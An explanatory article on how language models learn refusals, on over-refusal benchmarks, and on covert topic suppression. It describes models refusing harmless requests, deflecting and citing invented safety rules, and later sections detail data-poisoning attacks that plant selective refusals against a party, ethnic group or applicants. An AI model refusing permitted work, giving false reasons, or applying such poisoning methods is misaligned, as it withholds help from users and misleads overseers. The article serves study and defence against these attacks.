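# Refusals as a means of covert topic suppression in language models

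## How language models are trained to refuse

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots built on language models answer most requests. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, with or without giving a reason. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb or stalking a former partner. But the same kind of training works on any subject. A developer, a government pressuring a developer, or a stranger who tampers with the training data can make a model decline questions about a political party or a group of people, and the reply may look exactly like ordinary caution. Topic suppression is withholding help on a topic, viewpoint or group for reasons other than the harm the help could do. It is covert when nobody tells the user about it or when the user gets a false reason. Recognising it takes some knowledge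 of how ordinary refusals arise.

### From predicting text to declining requests

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text well. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but no settled habit of refusing. A pretrained model asked about poisons may continue as a chemistry textbook would.

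The developer next fine-tunes the model on requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models, using the same prediction training as before. The developer then trains the model on preferences. Each example contains a request and two candidate replies, with the better one marked, and training makes the better reply more probable and the worse one less probable. Some developers train the model on these examples directly. Others first train a second model to score replies, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

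Refusal training teaches a model which requests to decline. For example, the fine-tuning data might pair the request "How do I open my neighbour's front door while she is on holiday?" with the reply "I can't help with getting into someone else's home." Another example might ask how to open the lock on the user's own shed after losing the key, with a reply that gives instructions. Each pass over the first pair makes the model more likely to begin its reply to similar requests with "I can't help", while each pass over the second makes it more likely to give instructions for requests like that one. The model has to learn from thousands of such pairs what separates the declined requests from the answered ones, because the procedure doesn't state a rule about burglary. At the preference stage, the request about the neighbour's door might appear again with two replies, a refusal and a working method,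 with the refusal marked as the better one.

Developers usually keep the contents of these examples secret. Tulu-3, an open model, is an exception because its safety data are public. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) counts 36 topics in those data. Not all of them concern harm, as some examples teach the model to decline incomplete requests or questions about its personal preferences. The equivalent data for Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral are largely undocumented, so outsiders have to infer the rules from the models' replies.

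### Why refusal spreads

The request about the neighbour's door contains harmless phrases, such as "How do I", "open" and "front door". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that such phrases become cues for refusal simply because they appeared alongside harmful content in training. In their example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video can teach a model to associate refusal with "create a video" and even with "Can you help me".

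They write the objective of refusal training as a weighted sum:

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the wanted reply a lower probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce L. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the refusals, so at α = 1 the model trains only on refusals.

To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests while keeping the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about opening it legally. They gave these rewritten requests to a version of Meta's Llama 3 modified to refuse very little. The model declined 3.6% of them before refusal training and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still declined 71% when the training gave most of the weight to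 harmless examples (α = 0.2). The model refused looser paraphrases less often, declining 45% of those furthest from the original wording.

Adding harmless examples helps only if they resemble the harmful ones. A model retrained with about 22,000 general-purpose instructions as the harmless half of its data refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one retrained with 248 examples built from the cleaned-up requests refused 1%. These are small models under crude refusal training, and commercial models do far better, but the direction of the effect is clear. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks how refusal spreads to normal requests during training. In a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing a normal request reached about 10% in the early and middle phases, because each step that makes the model more likely to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse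 others it represents similarly.

Training models to refuse harmful requests also leads them to refuse some harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Over-refusal can be deliberate, but it can also occur without intent or errors in the training data. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained on correct labels still reject harmless queries, and that existing remedies do little to explain why. The similarity between harmless and harmful requests is probably a large part of the reason, but not all of it.

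Accidental over-refusal is also more common on some subjects than others. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, put harmless borderline questions to a range of models. On average, the models refused 16.3% of those about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. So if a model refuses harmless political questions more often than harmless questions about crime, that alone is weak evidence of suppression, because it may just be the usual accidental over-refusal.

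### Testing for over-refusal

The first dedicated test of unnecessary refusals was XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues built from 250 safe prompts in ten categories and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a typical safe prompt as one that uses an alarming word in an innocent sense, such as "kill a process", which means to stop a computer program. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

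XSTest is now mostly of historical interest for leading models, which have become less likely to refuse its well-known safe prompts but still refuse many other harmless ones. In August 2026, Jordan ran six commercial models through ten public test sets (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but 15% to 45% of the queries in *FalseReject* (2025), a newer collection of 16,000 harmless but toxic-looking queries in 44 categories.

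*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends XSTest into the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB), which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of twelve types. It also adds a second test of 30 conversational scenarios in which each request is safe only in context. Among the four models tested on the single prompts, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fully refused 1.2% of the safe ones, and Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, fully refused 23.4%. Qwen2-VL refused 48% of questions about historical events, such as the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre, and DeepSeek-Coder refused 20%, while the other two models answered all of them. Qwen2-VL also refused 40% of prompts about violence to objects, such as strangling a tangle of Christmas lights, so its refusals of historical questions may not reflect censorship of history, though someone who saw only those refusals might well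 suspect it.

### Where a refusal can arise

Training is only one of the places where someone can install a refusal. The table separates five layers.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the user sees | Does it travel with a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone who can slip examples in | Nothing directly | The data do not; their effect on the weights does |
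| Model weights | The developer; for an open-weight model, also anyone who modifies a copy | A refusal in the model's own words | Yes |
| Adapter | Whoever trained it, often a third party | The same kind of refusal | Only if it comes with the copy or someone has merged it into the weights |
| System prompt | The company that runs the application | The same kind of refusal, usually without the instruction behind it | No |
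| Outside filter | The model's provider or the cloud host | An error, a stock message or a reply that breaks off | No, unless someone installs it separately |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A downloaded copy runs without the provider's filter and system prompt but keeps what training put into the weights. Rager and colleagues found political refusals in one such model, DeepSeek-R1-70B. Downloaders can retrain their copy, but few can afford to retrain all of it, so most use adapters. These are small sets of added weights, often of a type called LoRA, that change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) point out in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* that application developers routinely download adapters from sharing sites such as Hugging Face. Their poisoning experiments exploit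 the risk that an adapter made by a stranger can contain refusals the stranger put there.

A system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator puts ahead of the user's message. Its effect on refusals varies widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested four alternative system prompts on 36 of its requests for help with protein design. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other companies. An audit that runs a model under one system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in an application that uses another.

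Outsiders can most easily confuse the outside filter with the model. Jordan separated the two by reading the status codes that come with each reply when a program sends the request. Over 7,664 prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, while a filter stopped another 794 prompts before or during the reply. The test sets class 517 of the filtered prompts as harmless. A separate program therefore caused about half of what looked like Opus 5's caution. Two of the other five models had no such input blocks. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, examined political refusals in ten models with the cloud hosts' optional filters switched off, so that it would measure the models underneath. That is sensible for comparing models, but it leaves out restrictions that a user of the finished product may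 meet.

### Counting refusals

A refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that a model refuses, so it depends on which replies count as refusals. The simplest method searches for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but it can overcount or undercount refusals. In Jordan's data, a phrase search put GPT-5 mini's rate at 32.8%, while judges who considered the whole reply put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with an apology and then answered. For Opus 5, which tends to decline conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

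A classifier for harmful content does not detect over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that the refusal of a harmless request is harmless text, so the classifier correctly labels it safe.

Human coders can handle odd replies but are slow, so many researchers now use another language model to classify replies and check a sample by hand. Jordan used two judge models from companies other than the one under test and counted a refusal only when both agreed. One human coder then labelled 100 deliberately difficult replies and matched the judges on 91% of the cases where the two judges agreed. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges had reported a refusal where the human saw an answer. The Oversight Board's experts first labelled 1,090 replies, then used them to build a separate classifier for each type of request. The classifiers were 97% accurate on 390 new replies.

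Neither method settles how to treat partial answers, which are becoming more common by design. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes OpenAI's move away from flat refusals. Older training taught a model to comply or decline based on the request, whereas the newer method, used for GPT-5, focuses on whether the reply is safe and helpful. The model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe reply therefore receives no reward, however useful it is, and a bare "I can't help" receives little. Human reviewers rated GPT-5's reply more helpful than the older o3's in 56% of comparisons and less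 helpful in 32%. The two models differ in other ways too, but a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in safety training gave a similar result.

A model can now withhold the same details and show a lower refusal rate, which complicates counting refusals. OpenAI's researchers graded helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a flat refusal at 1 and a partial answer at 3. Weidener and colleagues used five categories: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Indirect refusal covers deflection, in which a model withholds the requested help without saying so, for example by changing the subject. Across 19 models, direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of replies, or 47.3% with partial compliance and unusable responses included.

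Researchers also define refusal differently. If a model is asked for Harry Potter's passport number and replies that it does not know, XSB codes the reply as a partial refusal. Under Jordan's rules, replying that a fictional character has no passport counts as compliance. The choice of definition matters more for political questions. The Oversight Board counted a flyer that praised the leader it should have criticised as a refusal. It also counted any reply to a yes-or-no question that presented both sides evenly without choosing one. Under Jordan's rules, a broader treatment of the same question can still count as an answer.

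## When a refusal is covert suppression

A refusal rate shows how often a model declines but not why. As Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out, it can't separate a generally cautious model from one that restricts politics in particular. Four further questions help:

1. Does the model refuse selectively, by topic, viewpoint or group?
2. Does the refusal track the harm that an answer could do?
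3. Does the user learn the real reason?
4. Did someone intend the refusal?

A refusal is topic suppression if it is selective in a way that does not correspond to harm. It is covert if the user never learns the real reason, meaning whatever produces the refusal, even if nobody chose it. The definition does not require intent, though intent matters for deciding whom to blame and what to repair.

### Applying the four questions

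The question about harm is the hardest to apply, because accidental over-refusal also withholds harmless help. Suppose a model declines "How did the Greens attack the budget?" because training led it to treat "attack" as a sign of harm, although it is a poor one. The model will probably answer if the user writes "criticise" instead, and it will decline the original question about the Conservatives too. A model that is suppressing the Greens will decline with either verb, but it will answer the same question about the Conservatives.

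Suppression can also involve requests that a model would be right to decline. If a chatbot writes insults about one religion and refuses to write them about another, each refusal is defensible, but the insults are about equally harmful and the chatbot protects only one group from them.

Refusals are harder to judge when the danger comes from a government. A leaflet criticising the Saudi monarchy could get its author arrested in Riyadh, but that risk alone doesn't justify refusing to write it. If it did, any government could make a topic "harmful" by punishing people who discuss it. It helps to check whether the model is more likely to refuse when the user is in more danger. The Oversight Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia, which Australian law allows. A model that refuses them as readily as it would refuse someone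 in Riyadh isn't responding to the risk they face. Some of them may have relatives in Riyadh, but a warning would serve them better than a refusal.

A company can partly disclose a policy by publishing it, even if its chatbot never mentions it. Anthropic, for example, states that it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", which might explain why Claude declines to give an opinion, but many users will not have read the statement. Publication still lets critics hold the company to its policy. The model's own explanation is less useful. The Oversight Board warns that the reasons models give for their behavior are unreliable, so a user can get a false reason even if nobody decided to lie.

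Suppression can also be more or less intentional. Liu and colleagues describe a company that risks punishment if its model answers a forbidden question but not if it refuses a permitted one. The company's safest policy is to refuse more than the law requires. Legislators then intended some of the refusals and the company accepted the rest, perhaps without anyone having considered the specific questions involved. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), report that the Chinese model DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Probably no one intended to suppress this advice. Pan and Xu suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have caused the refusal.

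Topic suppression also differs from bias in what a model says, because it withholds help instead of giving slanted help of poor quality. The two overlap, because what a model leaves out also shapes the picture it gives. Pan and Xu therefore treat censorship as one source of bias, and distinguish it from the biases that models pick up from society. If a model writes fair leaflets for one party but none for its rival, its output as a whole is biased.

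### Four invented cases

The table applies the questions to four imaginary chatbots.

| Chatbot | Selective? | Tracks harm? | Real reason disclosed? | Intended? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines all election questions and explains the company's policy | Yes, by topic | Partly | Yes | Yes | Openly declared limit |
| Declines questions about one party, replying "I don't discuss politics" | Yes, by viewpoint | No | No | Unknown | Covert topic suppression |
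| Declines a request by citing a safety rule that does not exist | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Undecided |
| Avoids a subject that was taboo in its training text | Yes, by topic | No | No | No | Covert topic suppression that nobody planned |

The company behind the election chatbot may fear that out-of-date information will send voters to the wrong polling station. That is a real harm, but it hardly justifies refusing questions about the election of 1945. Although the policy is too broad, it is not covert suppression, because users know about it and can look elsewhere. It would be covert suppression if the company's real motive were to avoid annoying a minister, though an outsider might see no difference in the replies.

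The one-party chatbot is worse, but a supporter of that party who asks a single question sees much the same thing as a user of the election chatbot. The selectivity appears only when someone asks about another party.

An invented safety rule is evidence of covert suppression when the refusal is also selective. The Oversight Board gives examples of models that claimed a general rule against criticising world leaders and then criticised some of them. An invented rule alone does not prove suppression, because a chatbot might cite a non-existent "Rule 12" when declining to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the refusal would still be right.

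The inherited taboo is the most debatable case. A model trained largely on newspapers that never discussed a certain massacre, for example, might learn to decline questions about it. It makes sense to call this suppression and treat blame as a separate matter, although the word seems to imply a suppressor and here there is none. The user still gets no help and no true explanation, and the replies could be identical to those of a model that someone had deliberately silenced. A developer who learns of the taboo and leaves it in place has also made a choice.

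### Narrow and broad definitions of censorship

Pan and Xu use "censorship" more narrowly, only for content restrictions that a government legally compels companies to carry out. This follows research on authoritarian states, which usually leave enforcement to private firms. The definition makes clear who is responsible and separates state control from prejudices that a model absorbed by accident. But a model's replies can't establish that a restriction meets this definition. Pan and Xu found large differences between Chinese and other models, but caution that their study does not establish that regulation caused them.

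The Oversight Board focuses on the effect on the speaker, arguing that when models extend illegitimate speech restrictions to people elsewhere, this could constitute "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not anyone intended it. It judges restrictions by international human rights law, which strongly protects political criticism. Researchers can look for this kind of censorship by comparing replies, without access to a company's files. But a proxy normally acts on someone's behalf, and the Board can't tell whether any government asked for the refusals it recorded. It lists biased training data, the interaction of different training methods and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, alone or together. The term therefore covers accidental refusals as well as those a company has secretly agreed with a government.

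The definitions classify the invented cases very differently. Pan and Xu's definition would exclude the inherited taboo, and would exclude the one-party chatbot unless a government had ordered its refusals. It would include a legally required restriction that the company announced openly, because it doesn't require secrecy. The Board's phrase would cover the inherited taboo if the taboo matched a repressive law, but it fits the one-party chatbot less well if the owner simply dislikes the party. Covert topic suppression includes both the taboo and the one-party chatbot, but not the announced restriction. It also includes tampering with training data by a stranger, though "censor" is an odd word for such a person.

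### Friction

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argued in her 2018 book *Censored* that censorship can work without making information unobtainable. Liu and colleagues summarise her idea as friction, meaning that making information harder to obtain deters many people, even if determined ones can get round the restriction. Pan and Xu apply the same reasoning to language models. A user refused by one chatbot can usually find the information through a search engine, a library or another model, but Pan and Xu still count an answer that withholds correct information as a sign of censorship, because it makes the information harder to obtain.

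Refusals harm uninformed users more than informed ones. Pan and Xu note that politically informed users may ask sensitive questions largely to test the system, and lose little when it refuses. Someone who asks who a dissident is because they have never heard of her loses more. They have no particular reason to think a second search would be worthwhile, so a refusal that would delay an expert by half a minute may end their inquiry.

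Competition should limit the damage only if users notice a restriction, resent it, and can easily switch. OpenAI (2025) relies on competition in its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. It gives companies that build on its models wide latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". But even users who switch may meet the same refusal in the next application because, as the Oversight Board points out, one underlying model can power many products.

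### Refusal as a hiding place

Friction explains why a refusal can be effective. A separate argument holds that refusal is also a good way to avoid getting caught:

1. Users expect models to refuse some requests, so one more refusal arouses little suspicion.
2. Each refusal is visible only to the user who receives it.
3. A bare refusal makes no factual claim about the topic that anyone could check.
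4. Therefore someone who wants to suppress a topic secretly has good reason to do it through refusals.

Users expect ordinary models to refuse some harmless questions, so a single refusal is weak evidence of deliberate suppression. As a rough calculation, suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a model suppresses a topic, and that a suppressing model would refuse every question about it. Suppose also that ordinary models refuse 13.3% of harmless questions about sensitive history or politics, the average on SSP-Bench. By Bayes' rule, one refusal multiplies the odds of suppression by 1/0.133, or about 7.5, which raises the probability from 1% to only about 7%. If ordinary models refused just 1% of such questions, the same refusal would raise it to about 50%. A developer who reduces accidental over-refusal therefore also makes suppression easier to detect.

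Several refusals would be much stronger evidence, but users seldom see one another's conversations. Liu and colleagues contrast this with social media, where researchers can find and count deleted posts. They add that a model's restrictions apply to requests, however they are phrased, and extend to everyday tasks such as drafting and translating, which post moderation never affected. Researchers therefore have no fixed collection of items to check for gaps.

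A bare refusal is harder to check than a false statement. A false statement about an election can be compared with the official result, but "I can't help with that" contains no claim to check. A refusal that gives a reason is easier to check, because someone can find out whether the rule exists and whether the model applies it to everyone. The least informative refusals therefore carry the least risk of exposure for the person behind them. Pan and Xu argue that suppression by a chatbot is also less obvious than traditional censorship, because a chatbot usually replies with something, such as an apology or a justification, while traditional censors remove pages or block access.

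A good objection to all this is that a refusal at least tells users they did not get what they asked for, so they can rephrase the question, ask elsewhere or post a screenshot. A slanted answer may leave them satisfied and misinformed, so a competent propagandist might well prefer it. Refusals are also easier to count. In Pan and Xu's study, a simple search for stock phrases in short replies agreed with human and model evaluations of refusal more than 90% of the time, while their measure of accuracy agreed with human judgements 83% of the time.

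Unlike a slanted answer, which hides the fact that anything is wrong, a refusal shows that the model withheld something. But it hides the motive well, because the omission looks like caution. Refusals can therefore hide deliberate suppression from individual users, but they are much less effective against auditors, who can send the same model thousands of requests and compare the results. Auditors are more likely to miss the suppression if they don't know which topic to test.

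### What developers promise

Developers could make it harder to hide suppression behind refusals by having their models state openly what they decline and why. OpenAI's Model Spec partly does this. In a section of the October 2025 version headed "No topic is off limits", OpenAI writes that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda". The section gives the example of a question about Tiananmen Square and marks two replies as violations. One changes the subject, and the other describes the square's monuments and national celebrations without mentioning the 1989 massacre. The second reply is deflection, so the norm covers more than open refusals.

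Under the Spec, as in GPT-5's safety training, partial help with a brief reason is better than a flat refusal, unless the user openly states an illicit purpose. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing confidential information.

That ranking allows some secrecy. A company building on OpenAI's models can explicitly mark its instructions as confidential, and the model should then protect them, if necessary by answering as though it did not know. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply is that the chatbot isn't sure. Explicit instructions can override the default rule against lying, but if the company has not asked for secrecy, the model should not lie to protect its instructions. OpenAI relies partly on its separate usage policies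 to stop companies from misleading people, and it promises not to let anyone use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Secretly blocking questions about one political party might break that promise, but users would still have to discover the block.

Local law creates another gap in OpenAI's commitments. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI commits to further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws, especially where fundamental human rights are at stake. It also promises that adapting a product to a country will not override any principle above the lowest of its five levels of authority, except where the law requires it. "No topic is off limits" is at that lowest level, so this promise does not cover it. OpenAI encourages other companies that use its models to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

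These are also statements of intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow it, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s in OpenAI's own compliance tests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

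## Refusals planted through poisoned training data

Several research groups have planted refusals in language models to find out how easily an outsider could do it. They used data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns behaviour its users did not choose. The first experiments made models refuse more requests of every kind. Later ones made models refuse requests about one topic or group and answer others normally, which is what covert suppression requires.

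### AutoPoison

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoPoison, an automated way to write poisoned examples. The attacker can add some examples to a collection of requests and replies but has no access to the model later trained on it. This is realistic because volunteers write some of these collections and can sign up anonymously. The attacker takes ordinary requests, has another language model write a plausible excuse for declining each one, and substitutes the excuses for the real answers.

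Shu and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples and used it to fine-tune three of Meta's OPT models, which had 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They then tested the models on human-written requests from a different dataset. The poisoned models generated new excuses for not answering questions that were not among the fine-tuning examples. One replied that it had no access to real-time information when asked which American state is the largest, and that it had no access to the air conditioner when asked how to fix one. An unpoisoned model answered both questions.

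The invented excuses made the attack harder to spot than a single stock apology, which Shu and colleagues tried for comparison. On a measure of how closely a reply relates to its request, the original answers scored 0.62, the excuses 0.59 and the apology 0.04. Someone checking the data for irrelevant replies would therefore have noticed only the apology. Models trained on the apology also gave fewer refusals with reasons as its share of the data rose.

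AutoPoison's refusals did not single out a topic, however, and the owner of a chatbot that declines questions about golf, geography and home repairs will probably replace it. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes a version that might stay in use longer. It reuses the AutoPoison refusals to prepare a model that behaves normally until a user fine-tunes it, and then begins to refuse harmless requests. This worked with some fine-tuning datasets but failed with Alpaca, a popular collection of general requests with helpful answers, probably because those answers trained the model to answer such requests.

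### How to make a planted refusal selective

In August 2025, Al Mamun and colleagues limited this general unhelpfulness to chosen topics with an attack they call Subversive Alignment Injection (SAI). The attacker trains an adapter, the small add-on described earlier, and uploads it to a public sharing site, where application developers choose it because it seems to follow instructions well. The attacker needs suitable graphics processors and a few thousand examples, but doesn't need to see the developers' code or their users' requests.

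In their main experiments, Al Mamun and colleagues trained the adapter on 10,000 examples. Of these, 8,500 were ordinary requests with helpful answers from Alpaca, 300 taught the model to decline harmful requests, as a responsible developer's data would, and 1,200 were poisoned. They repeated the experiment with four targets: men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. The first two were topics, but the poisoned requests for gamers and lawyers were written as those users might write them, so the model learned to refuse a kind of user.

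If the attack data contained only refusals, the model would probably also refuse other requests with similar wording, as happened for Xue and colleagues. Suppose an attacker pairs "Summarise the Democratic Party's position on farm subsidies" with a refusal. The model might learn to refuse questions about farm subsidies, about political parties in general, or even requests for summaries. To prevent this, the attacker adds the same request about the Republicans, paired with a proper answer. "Summarise", "position" and "farm subsidies" then appear equally often with refusals and with answers, so only the party's name helps the model predict which reply to give.

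Other researchers have found similar contrasts useful. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes an attack that makes a model hostile to one named person. The attack's training data pair hostile replies about that person with neutral replies to matched requests about other things. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which proposes a way to remove planted behaviour by editing a model's weights, examines an existing dataset for planting refusals that should appear only after a secret phrase. Models trained on it often refused without the phrase, so the dataset needed further examples to confine the refusals.

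It is less clear how much the answered examples contributed in SAI. Al Mamun and colleagues describe them for men and the Democratic Party but not for gamers and lawyers, yet all four attacks were about equally selective. The ordinary Alpaca examples may have provided enough contrast in the gamer and lawyer attacks. There is no comparison run with the answered examples removed.

### How often the models refused

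Al Mamun and colleagues tested each model on 100 requests per target. They first searched the replies for apologies and similar phrases, then used GPT-4 to check that no useful answer followed. The table gives the refusal rates when 1,200 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

| Model | Democratic Party | Men | Gamers | Lawyers | Other topics, average |
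|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 91% | 87% | 88% | 85% | 2.6% |
| Llama-13B | 93% | 88% | 90% | 88% | 2.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 93% | 88% | 90% | 91% | 2.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 90% | 86% | 89% | 88% | 2.4% |

Averaged over the four targets, the models refused about 88 to 90% of the targeted requests and about 2% of the others. They scored close to unpoisoned models on a general test of helpfulness and still declined most harmful requests, so a developer who ran only the usual quality and safety tests would have seen nothing wrong. These refusal rates may overstate what real users would encounter, because language models wrote both the training and test requests, and people's questions are more varied.

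The models refused less when fewer training examples were poisoned. At 2% of the data, Llama2-7B refused 68% of targeted requests, and the newer Llama3.1-8B refused about 72%. A narrower target required much less poisoned data. When the attackers suppressed only the Democratic Party's health policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data, or about 20 examples in a set of 10,000, was enough to make Llama2-7B refuse 73% of the relevant requests and Llama3.1-8B refuse 76%.

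Al Mamun and colleagues attribute the difference to how many contexts a topic comes up in. Men appear in questions about health, clothes, history, law and almost everything else, so a model that has learned to refuse the health questions will still answer the rest. The party's health policy is a much narrower topic. They also note that the answered examples raise the poisoning rate, so the 1,200 attack examples probably include answers as well as refusals.

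In SAI's main experiments, the attacker assembles the whole training set and publishes the finished adapter. "Poisoning 0.2% of the training data" can wrongly suggest that a stranger slipped 20 examples into someone else's dataset, as in AutoPoison. An attacker who controls the whole set could also poison 12% or 50% of it. A low percentage helps mainly if someone inspects the data or if the adapter's weights would otherwise look suspicious. These experiments show that a malicious supplier can make a very selective adapter, which is worrying, but they are weaker evidence about what a stranger could do by contributing a few examples.

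### Further fine-tuning

Developers often train a downloaded adapter further for a particular application. Al Mamun and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning a poisoned Llama2-7B on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. The refusals became rarer, but after 150 passes through the examples, the model still refused 26% of requests about the Democratic Party, 27% of those about men, 20% of those from lawyers and 19% of those from gamers.

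These weaker refusals might be harder for a tester to recognise than the original ones. A model that refuses nine in ten questions about a party has an obvious problem, but one that refuses a quarter of them may just seem unreliable, especially if the user gets an answer on the second attempt. The cricket examples contained nothing about the targets, so training on good answers about the Democratic Party should work better, though a developer would first have to suspect that the party was a target.

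### The medical chatbot

One demonstration uses ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that starts by asking for the user's name, gender, age and ethnicity. Ethnicity can matter to medical advice, so the question looks reasonable. Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned an adapter for Llama-7B to refuse South Asian patients, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, together with the usual safety examples. They tested it with 100 medical questions from South Asian patients and the same 100 from patients of other ethnicities.

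With 1% of the original data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of the questions from South Asian patients and almost none of the questions from others. A patient who was refused would have little reason to suspect discrimination, because medical chatbots often tell people to see a doctor. The 10,000 medical examples did not remove the refusals, although they presumably included answers to many ordinary health questions.

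Al Mamun and colleagues also tested Llama2-7B on nine other kinds of task, including business, education and marketing, with the user's profile included in each request. At the same poisoning rate, the model refused up to 40% of requests from the targeted ethnic group and less than 10% of those from an untargeted group.

### The CV screener and demographic parity difference

A planted refusal can also harm people who never speak to the chatbot. In the CV experiment, Llama2-13B first summarised each applicant's CV and then judged from the summary whether the applicant suited the job. The poisoned examples taught the model to decline to summarise CVs from Stanford graduates. Their summaries therefore contained none of their qualifications, and the model usually judged them unsuitable. The applicant would see only a rejection, and a busy recruiter might never open the summary.

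Al Mamun and colleagues tested 100 CVs from Stanford graduates who suited the job, then changed only the name of the university and tested them again. With 1% of the data poisoned, the system rejected 27% of the Stanford versions and 2% of the others. They report such gaps as a demographic parity difference, which compares how often two groups get a favourable result:

ΔDP = |P(favourable result, group A) − P(favourable result, group B)|

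Here a favourable result means passing the screening. The Stanford versions passed 73% of the time and the others 98%, so:

ΔDP = |0.73 − 0.98| = 0.25, or 25 percentage points

The published figure of about 27% is the Stanford rejection rate with nothing subtracted. The two-point discrepancy is minor, but similar rounding may affect the medical result, where the refusal rate and the difference are both 23%. The subtraction is correct in the main experiments, where Llama2-7B refused 90.5% of targeted requests and 2.0% of others, and the published difference is 88.5%.

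With only 100 CVs in each group, chance could also move the gap by roughly nine points either way, if one treats the groups as independent samples. Even at the low end, the screener would be badly biased. But demographic parity difference (ΔDP) measures only the size of a gap, not whether it is justified. A screener that rejected more applicants from one university because they lacked the required degree could have the same ΔDP without any poisoning. The evidence that this gap is unjustified therefore comes mainly from Al Mamun and colleagues' test design, which used suitable candidates and changed only the university.

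### Training shared among several parties

The attacker has less control in federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. Hospitals might do this to avoid exchanging patients' records. Each party fine-tunes its own copy of the model and sends the resulting adapter weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back to every party. The process then repeats.

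Al Mamun and colleagues simulated ten parties with 500 examples each. When one party trained entirely on attack data, the shared model refused 58.75% of targeted requests on average, with a demographic parity difference of about 49 points. The refusal rate rose to 66.25% when the malicious party also gave mistakes on targeted requests more weight in its training objective. In both versions, the model refused fewer than 10% of other requests.

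This is better evidence about a dishonest contributor than the downloaded adapter is, because nine-tenths of the data came from honest parties. But one party in ten is a large share, so the result is weak evidence about a project with one malicious contributor among 10,000.

The nearest independent parallel involves a filter outside the model. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a safety classifier that developers keep up to date by collecting new attempts to evade it, having a language model write variations on each, and retraining the classifier on them. An attacker could hide instructions in a submitted attempt that made the language model write harmless requests instead, which then entered the training data labelled as unsafe.

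With at most 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier flagged nearly all harmless requests mentioning one company's chatbot and a much smaller share of those mentioning its rivals. It could also learn to flag a school or university subject. An attack on professional law blocked 98% of harmless law questions, while five such attacks blocked an average of 4.7% of questions on other subjects. Huang and colleagues suggest commercial sabotage as a motive, and note that a developer is less likely to notice a narrow attack than a broad one. The law attack failed completely when they replaced the language model with one trained to ignore hidden instructions, though they expect stronger attacks to get past that defence.

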